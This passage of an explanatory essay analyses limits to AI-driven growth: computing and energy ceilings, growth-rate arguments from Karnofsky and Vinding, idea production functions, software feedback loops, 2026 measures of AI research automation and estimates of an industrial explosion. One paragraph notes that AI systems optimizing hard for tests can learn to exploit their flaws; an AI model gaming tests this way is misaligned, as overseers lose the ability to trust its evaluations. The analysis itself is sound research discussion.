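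The note then combines possible gains in software and hardware into a single measure, effective computing, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Chips might become about a million times more efficient. AI chips use only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and the energy supply could also grow. Multiplied together, the gains leave room for about 10²³ times more effective computing using energy on Earth, and about 10³² times more using the Sun's whole output.

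A 10²³-fold increase in effective computing would not necessarily make AI 10²³ times as intelligent. If each equal step in ability took ten times as much effective computing as the last, that increase would give only 23 steps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, considers both this case and one in which ability grows in proportion to computing, and concludes that nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth. The estimates support the claim that AI could go well beyond human ability before reaching physical limits, but not any particular forecast of what it could do at that point.

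### Energy in doublings

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 8,500 times that rate, so human energy use would have to double about 13 times to match it. The Sun's whole output is about 2 × 10¹³ times present use, or about 44 doublings. Because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, the last 31 doublings would require collectors in space.

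No one could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Clouds and ice reflect some of it back into space, solar cells lose much of the rest, and crops and forests need it too. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times present energy use. That is about a third of the energy in all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so these limits reduce the possible growth in energy use by only about one and a half doublings.

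Nuclear power doesn't depend on sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes this point about computing, where real machines also give off far more heat than Landauer's minimum. If people used 100 times as much energy as now, all from nuclear reactors, the heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about as strong as the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. The practical ceiling for nuclear power on Earth may therefore be only about seven doublings of energy use away, unless people find a way to cool the planet.

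Better solar cells could contribute only about one of the 44 doublings, since the best laboratory cells are already within a factor of two of their limit. Nearly all the rest would have to come from building more collectors, and the time needed would depend on how fast machines could build more machines. The energy gap therefore mostly reflects how little people have built, and is a poor measure of how much they have left to invent.

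### How long growth can last

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky uses similar arithmetic to argue that economic growth at its present rate must end. He adapts a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias, which supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. It would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass and assuming that all its atoms are hydrogen, the lightest kind. In 8,200 years nobody could travel beyond the galaxy's outer reaches, some 129,000 light-years away, without going much faster than light, so people would need to support several economies the size of today's on every atom.

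One objection is that people could perhaps go on getting richer without using more matter, by making better things. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers with an extreme case. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person having a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this adds only about 116 years.) If growth continued at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better still.

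Karnofsky says he never meant this argument as a mathematical proof, and it isn't one, because no law of physics caps how much people can value an experience. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects 2 per cent growth to last, since the only evidence is a trend a couple of centuries old. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, accepts that 8,200 more years at that rate seems infeasible.

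Growth in energy use would reach physical limits sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would double about every 30 years and match the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years, after 44 doublings. Karnofsky cites a calculation that it would match the combined output of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years after that.

The atom calculation limits how many times the economy can double. A factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ is about 234 doublings, which would take 8,200 years at 2 per cent annual growth, less than 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and about 20 years if it doubled every month. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives good reason to think that the period of growth will be short compared with the time that civilization might last, but it is not evidence that growth will end soon, because the date depends almost entirely on how fast the economy grows.

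Some readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies, much as he did about the slower timeline, that a few thousand years is very little on a scale of billions. This reply doesn't show that the limit is any closer. For that, he relies on his separate claim that AI could make growth much faster.

### Are the limits already slowing growth?

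Karnofsky thinks growth could slow gradually until it stops, but he considers an explosion more likely because growth has sped up over thousands of years. The writer Magnus Vinding thinks a gradual slowdown is the most likely outcome and that it began decades ago. World economic growth averaged more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s. By his reckoning, this is the first time in economic history that growth has been slower after three doublings of the economy than before them.

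Vinding argues that many important technologies, including motors, pumps and power lines, are near physical limits and can't get much better, and that signals can't travel much faster. Engineers can't make a silicon transistor smaller than an atom, and quantum effects will probably stop them before that. Vinding draws on the economist Robert Gordon, who argued that much of the growth between 1870 and 1970 came from improvements that can happen only once. When a technology reaches its limit, people can get more from it only by building more of it, which costs more than making it better. Because an economy needs all its parts, those that have stopped improving should hold back the rest. Vinding calls each piece of this evidence weak but thinks that together they make explosive growth unlikely.

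The computing record supports him in part. The number of computations a processor could perform per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the recent improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at about 40 per cent a year, or a doubling about every two years. Progress has slowed but not stalled, and chips are still millions of times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Construction has also been fast, with the record power capacity for a single data centre doubling every 10 months since mid-2024. This isn't evidence of better technology, but it does show that growth by building more can be fast.

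In an online discussion of Vinding's argument, one critic said that he had picked technologies that are near their limits, and gave heat pumps, crops and rock-crushing as counterexamples. Vinding replied that he had never claimed his examples were typical. Another critic argued that progress usually comes from new technologies, so we can infer little about future progress from motors and power lines that are already nearly perfect. Even if existing power sources never improved, a new one such as fusion could greatly increase the energy supply. Vinding answered that some limits apply to any technology, such as the speed of light for sending signals. This is true, but it supports his argument only where speed or efficiency limits economic growth.

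The same critic pointed out that someone in the year 0 could have made Vinding's argument, predicting that growth would slow because farming, cities and trade were one-off gains. Growth later sped up because a growing population put more effort into finding new ideas. Vinding replied that people then had not reached any fundamental limit like the speed of light, and had not seen growth fall over several doublings. The critic accepted that falling growth counts against an explosion, but thought slower population growth probably explained much of the decline. If so, AI systems that did the work of researchers could reverse it, as long as extra research effort can still speed up growth.

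Genewein and colleagues agree with Vinding that obstacles usually slow accelerating growth in finite natural systems long before it reaches a theoretical limit. They add that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and that no one knows when such obstacles will start to matter there.

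## How much AI could speed up research

Whether AI could reverse the slowdown in growth depends on how much research effort it would add and how much technology that effort would produce. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the world needed a roughly 20-fold increase in the effective number of researchers between 1930 and 2020 to keep the rate of technological progress roughly constant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort was growing by at most about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year.

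### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They thought AI would probably reach parity within two decades and might do so well within one.

Their growth estimate multiplies two growth rates from early 2025. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of copies of a model of a given ability that the same chips could run was growing about tenfold a year. If companies used all these gains to run more copies, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

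The tenfold figure rests mainly on prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Less than three years later, a better model could do this for about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that running costs should fall about as fast as training becomes more efficient, at roughly tenfold a year. But in a note they cite a rule that a model needs four times as much effective training to become twice as cheap to run. By that rule, a tenfold gain in training would make models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year.

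Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms make models about three times cheaper to run each year. They attribute part of the fall in prices to competition. But even 8-fold annual growth would multiply effort by about a billion in ten years, so correcting for competition matters less than it first seems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe two scenarios for the decade after parity:

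| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train models | none | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Computing used to run models | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | 10⁷ times, or 5-fold a year | 10¹⁴ times, or 25-fold a year |

The conservative scenario assumes that electricity shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Its assumption about algorithms is less cautious. In a separate forecast by the same authors, also without self-acceleration, algorithms improve only 1,000-fold in a decade, even though training runs grow 10,000-fold. In the conservative scenario, algorithms improve ten times as much with no growth in training runs.

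The assumed pace of 2.5-fold a year matches one recent finding. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers made those gains while their computing budgets were growing fast, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress has historically depended on such growth.

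### From research effort to technology

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that economists use to relate research to technological growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

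The first, λ, covers crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. At the assumed λ of 0.75, 100 times as many researchers would speed up research only about 30-fold. This may be too pessimistic for AI. Some economists argue that about half of the apparent crowding comes from a fall in average ability, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. Average ability would not fall as identical copies of an AI system were added.

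The second, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimated it at 2.4, which means that each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given effort produces by a factor of about five. Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing effort. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the equation gives long-run growth in technology of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. The paper uses this as its normal pace. A century at that pace multiplies productivity by about 3.5, so a "century in a decade" means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

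The equation has an exact solution for any path of effort:

(A_T/A₀)^β = 1 + β × g₀ × ∫ (S/S₀)^λ dt

Here g₀ is the starting growth rate of 1.25 per cent, and the integral is total research effort over the period, discounted for crowding. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year and the integral over ten years is about 145,000. Multiplying by β × g₀, which is 0.03, and adding 1 gives about 4,340. The 2.4th root of that is about 33, so productivity would rise 33-fold, as much as it would in 280 years at the normal pace.

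MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 50-fold rise and more than 300 years of progress for the same scenario. They say they calculated this numerically. Calculating the decade in one-year steps, with each year's effort set at its year-end level, gives a rise of about 49-fold, which probably explains the difference. This difference has little effect on their argument.

They give no corresponding figure for the aggressive scenario, but the integral is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, which raises productivity about 3,750-fold, or 660 years' worth of progress. The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one, but produces less than two and a half times as many years of progress. Under this equation, an estimate of AI growth can therefore be wrong by a very large factor and still imply extremely fast progress.

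### What a century in a decade would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. Because of crowding, making technology advance ten times faster immediately would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times its usual rate, to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by a further 29, for a total of about 620.

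AI effort would probably grow more smoothly than this. With no initial jump, solving the equation directly shows that effort would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. That is more than four times the paper's figure, but still thousands of times less than the growth in its conservative scenario.

Growth in computing power alone would almost be enough to produce the forecast progress. If algorithms stopped improving at parity and the computing used to run models still grew 1,000-fold, the equation would give about 80 years of progress in the decade. So doubts about the algorithmic part of the conservative scenario weaken the forecast only slightly, and much less than doubts about the equation itself.

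The equation treats research as pure thinking and leaves out time spent waiting for laboratories or factories. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They say their conservative case gives "a ten billion-fold increase", but their table gives ten million-fold, which exceeds the requirement by a factor of about a thousand rather than a million.

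In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that progress might be much faster still, perhaps 1,000 years' worth in a decade, compared with the 660 years that the equation gives for his aggressive scenario. He also said that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, do not share many of his views because they tend to expect long-standing trends to continue.

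### Would it reach the ceiling?

The equation estimates how much technology would advance in the decade, but it includes no upper limit on productivity. Whether civilization would approach maturity therefore depends on how much further productivity can rise. The conservative scenario would fall short of the limit if it is more than about 33 times today's productivity, and the aggressive scenario would fall short if it is more than about 3,750 times.

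The table below uses the same equation to show how long technology would take after parity to reach ceilings of different heights. It assumes that research effort grows for ten years and then stays constant, and that ideas get harder to find at the same rate all the way to the ceiling.

| Ceiling, compared with today's productivity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 years | 4 years |
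| 100 times | 21 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | about 3,000 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 times | about 760,000 years | 14 years |

In the conservative scenario, reaching a ceiling of 100 times today's productivity takes two decades, while reaching a ceiling of 1,000 times takes three millennia. The wait is so much longer because each tenfold rise in productivity takes about 250 times as much accumulated research effort, and effort eventually stops growing. Research effort could keep growing, but to reach 1,000 times today's productivity within ten years after the conservative decade, civilization would need about 2,000 times as much research effort as it had by the end of that decade.

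Nobody has a good estimate of the ceiling on productivity, and the physical limits of individual technologies do not combine into one figure. If Vinding is right that technologies near their limits hold back the whole economy, the ceiling may be low. Civilization would then reach it sooner, though with much less wealth than the more dramatic forecasts suggest. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt explosive growth, but a weaker one to doubt that the ceiling is close.

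Productivity is also an imperfect guide to when inventions that shift power would run out, since a new weapon could overturn the balance of power between states without raising economic output.

### Do ten million times more researchers help that much?

The equation assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. The economist Phil Trammell suggested an alternative, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include in a note. AI researchers would start with the work that is easiest to divide among many of them. As their numbers grew, they would be left with tasks that are harder and harder to divide, until there was almost nothing for extra researchers to do except wait for experiments to finish. To represent this, the note makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort:

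growth rate of A = θ × ln S

Here θ is a constant. In the note, the units of *S* are set so that 1 per cent more effort initially speeds up progress by 0.75 per cent, as in the main equation. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about 13 times the initial rate.

But technology would grow that fast only at the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, growth would average about 10.6 per cent a year, and the decade would bring about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Including it, with β again at 2.4, cuts the total to about 35 years. Even the aggressive scenario would produce only about 130 years of progress without that effect and about 50 with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that under Trammell's function "the case no longer seems clear".

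Past data cannot settle which function is better. Economists have fitted their equations to a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold, but the scenarios extend them to increases of ten million-fold or more. This uncertainty matters more than the exact growth rate of AI for the claim that AI would bring civilization near the ceiling within decades.

Counting AI effort in equivalent human researchers raises a related problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. A standard model that treats the two as interchangeable implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. If the paper is right, a company that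 made its AI models a million times cheaper to run, but no more capable, would not get a million times more useful research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that better researchers are worth more than extra ones, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that their estimate is probably too low because companies could use their gains to make AI systems smarter as well as more numerous. Kasparov's win supports this argument if AI keeps getting smarter, but it supports the objection if AI's ability stalls while costs keep falling.

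Genewein and colleagues describe one way that could happen, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which uses concepts that people have already developed. They argue that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI systems cannot form new concepts, they may do existing kinds of research very quickly but rarely open new fields. Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and suggest that large groups of AI systems might still get past the barrier.

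### The software feedback loop

The aggressive scenario assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which make AI systems better at finding algorithms, without more hardware. Such a loop does not always accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959. It must have saved time for the engineers designing the next photocopier, but far too little to sustain a feedback loop. Similarly, the first AI systems to do research might double the performance of their successors, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, so the gains would soon fade.

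The idea production function shows when the loop would accelerate. Suppose AI does all AI research and *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to *A*, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Replacing *S* with *A* makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

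The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the returns to research effort, or the number of times output doubles in the long run for each doubling of total research input. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1. For the whole economy, the figures of 0.75 and 2.4 give an *r* of about 0.3. Returns seem to be much higher for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

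The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the evidence as preliminary and list several things that could slow the loop. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. The most important open question may be how much computing power experiments need. If researchers can test ideas only on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments will need more computing power as those models grow, and the limited data suggest that better software alone could not then cause an explosion. If small experiments predict what works at large scale, this limit is much weaker. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to tell whether they do.

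MacAskill and Moorhouse give the loop a roughly even chance of accelerating. Their claim of a century of progress in a decade does not depend on it, since effort already grows 5-fold a year in their conservative scenario. The loop matters more for reaching the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's productivity, reaching it takes 9 years with the loop and 3,000 years without it, as the table above shows.

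Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could explode, fade quickly or do something in between. They add that estimates of *r* leave out the difficulty of checking whether each new system is really better. AI systems that optimize hard for a test can learn to exploit its flaws. Once systems are better than any human, people can no longer judge their work by comparing it with human work. If tests do not improve as fast as the systems, self-improvement could stall or produce systems that are good only at passing tests.

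### How close the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues show why an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow even if AI automated all AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, existing algorithms affect further progress in two ways. Researchers build on them directly, although they find the easiest improvements first. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements faster.

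Suppose that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency changes the rate of new improvements by *p* per cent through the direct route and raises AI capability by *s* per cent. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of new improvements by *q* per cent. Progress then accelerates on its own, with no more people or chips, if

p + q × s > 1

Any of these numbers could change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then slow when another input, such as data or computing power, runs short.

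Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI was to this threshold in September 2026. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the appearance of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. The effect had been growing, so they do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and self-reported gains are a weak basis for this calculation.

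Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI had not yet reached the threshold but was probably getting closer. They cite Anthropic's measure of the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact level.

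Programming changed even more. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 80 per cent of the company's code in 2026, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, and that each employee produced eight times as much code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to having agents write whole files. Yet Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

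These findings are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. If programming took half of researchers' time and became instantaneous, and the rest of the work stayed the same, research would at most double in speed. The extra code may also include a lot that nobody needed. Researchers still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean, and the pace of research depends increasingly on these steps as programming gets faster.

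OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

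OpenAI's researchers were using AI heavily by then. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess was that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the agents worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much faster they made discoveries.

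A test by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, came closer to measuring discoveries directly. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The record was hard to improve because people had already found the easier gains, but researchers at the frontier usually face the same difficulty.

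Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They cite several researchers who observe that AI now contributes to frontier research on its own, but makes only the easier advances. If that continues, each new generation of AI may bring a burst of easy gains and then leave the hard problems to people. Progress could speed up considerably without each advance speeding up the next, and the approach to the ceiling would then depend mostly on how fast companies could add computing power. But the range of tasks AI can do has been growing quickly, so a limit observed in 2026 may not last long.

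If AI sped up AI research, other fields would not necessarily progress as fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms on a fixed test, from the broad abilities that would help in the rest of the economy. AI research happens on computers and gives quick, measurable feedback, so it is one of the easiest kinds of research to automate.

Better measurements could narrow these uncertainties, but AI companies hold most of the data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, since companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research before anyone outside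 knew.

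## How fast the physical world could follow

An equation that relates research effort to technological progress leaves out most of what happens between an idea and a working machine. Some experiments have to run one after another, because the result of one determines the design of the next. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting three months and preceded by three months of thinking. The project takes five years. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take two and a half years, however many AI systems worked on it.

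Research also has to wait for equipment such as particle accelerators and chemical pilot plants to be built. Medical trials have to run long enough for the effect being measured to appear. To learn whether a drug helps 60-year-olds live longer, doctors have to wait until some of the people in the trial have died. Regulators then want evidence of safety, and customers may not want the product or may not know how to fit it into their work.

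MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in a decade despite these obstacles. They expect progress to concentrate in the fields where the obstacles are smallest, and they think that AI could choose more informative experiments and that simulation could replace some experiments.

Evidence from the fastest fields supports claims about average progress reasonably well, since rapid advances in software and mathematics could make up for slow ones in medicine. It is weaker evidence for technological maturity, which requires nearly every important capability, including those that advance slowly. Even average progress may suffer if, as Vinding argued, the parts of an economy that stop improving hold back the rest. The economists Jones and Tonetti, whose model has similar "weak links", estimate that businesses have historically automated about 2 per cent of the remaining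 tasks each year. Their baseline projection includes a slow growth explosion that leaves output only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would otherwise be. The projection depends on automation remaining gradual, and AI that could take over every task within a few years would break with that history.

If better-chosen experiments cut the invented project above from ten rounds to four, it would take one year instead of two and a half. More equipment would also save time. With 100 furnaces instead of one, a laboratory could compare 100 alloys in the time of a single firing, but each firing would take just as long, and someone would have to build the other 99 furnaces. Doctors can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring blood pressure instead of counting strokes, but only because earlier researchers followed patients long enough to learn that blood pressure predicts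 strokes.

Simulation is most reliable where people have already done many experiments. The United States last set off a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has since relied on computer models, which its engineers can check against more than 1,000 earlier test explosions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Without such data, researchers need to know the underlying laws and have enough computing power to apply them. So simulation probably helps more with refining familiar technologies than with discovering unfamiliar ones.

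These three replies make it plausible that AI could speed up many fields severalfold using existing laboratories. Going much further would take more laboratories, power stations and factories, and the pace would then depend on how fast machines can make more machines.

### From human hands to robot factories

An industrial explosion is very rapid growth in physical production once machines build the machines. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of robots. Robots also improve more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, but a similar doubling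 for robots may take one to four years.

At first, people would keep doing the physical work and AI would direct them. A builder might wear a phone with a camera and microphone and get advice on each step, while other AI systems planned the whole site's work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would produce about twice as much, that better-run firms would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. They base the first two figures on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm.

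These gains may overlap. If the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, multiplying the gains counts the same advantage twice. Producing ten times as much metal would also take more ore and electricity, and before long more smelters, however few mistakes the operators make. Tenfold is more plausible as an upper limit on what better labour would allow than as a forecast of output.

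The next stage would remove the human workers. Individual robots probably could not copy themselves, but a large array of machines across many factories could make the parts for more machines until it had reproduced itself. The world's stock of robots last doubled over six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast a self-building stock could double with today's machines and plentiful AI labour.

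One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their physical capital. If they had made only new capital goods, they could have doubled their stock in about two years, and very capable AI managers might cut that by a factor of two to four. The other way starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night as well as the best people would do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. But growth at that pace would also require building new factories within weeks, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Saving the wages of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year.

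The two methods therefore both give roughly one year, although an appendix to the same note ends by suggesting "a few years". Growth should then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles every year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Continued forever, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, which is impossible, so physical limits must slow the growth at some point.

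Davidson and Hadshar look to living things to guess how fast robots could double in number. Small organisms multiply faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their size through which to absorb material. The two therefore expect the final stage to be nanotechnology, with tiny machines that could build a very wide range of structures. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer from these cases that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

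Fruit flies show that matter can reproduce that fast. They are much weaker evidence that industry could, because they start from ripe fruit, whereas industry has to start from ore and make its own furnaces and computer chips.

### Binder's estimate of annual doubling

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, used industrial statistics instead in a 2026 series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of some 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

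An imaginary economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose it makes 100 tonnes a year, uses up 50 tonnes of that as raw material and needs 10 tonnes to replace worn-out machines. That leaves 40 tonnes for new machines. If it takes 80 tonnes of machines to produce 100 tonnes a year, the stock can grow by 40/80, or 50 per cent a year, and will double in about 1.4 years if growth is continuous. In symbols:

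g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here *a* is the raw material used per unit of output, *d* is the wear per unit of output, and *k* is the stock of machines needed for each unit of annual output. In a real economy, each industry has its own *a*, *d* and *k* for the products of every other industry. Binder uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate.

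Today's economy grows far more slowly, because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without people to staff them. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that nothing else new is invented. The table gives his results for plants that run day and night, as in a war economy, adding one obstacle at a time.

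| What the estimate includes | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and cleaner energy | 1.0 years |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

None of these obstacles changes the doubling time by much more than a factor of two. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, it rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. Construction delays matter because a half-finished factory ties up machines and materials that could have been producing. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings. Two-year delays would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.4 years, not counting costlier mining and energy. Quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil, and switching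 to solar power with batteries, at projected 2030 prices, would make the doubling time about 1.5 years.

Binder's result matches Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. They credit him as one of two people who suggested their first method, which uses the same kind of data as his. Both estimates also start from the day when machines can do all the work.

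The present economy also produces too little machinery to grow this fast. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output and would have to reach about 17 per cent. Binder therefore expects energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, to take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. If only 30 per cent of output were reinvested and new capital took a year to come into use, the first doubling of energy production would take nearly seven years.

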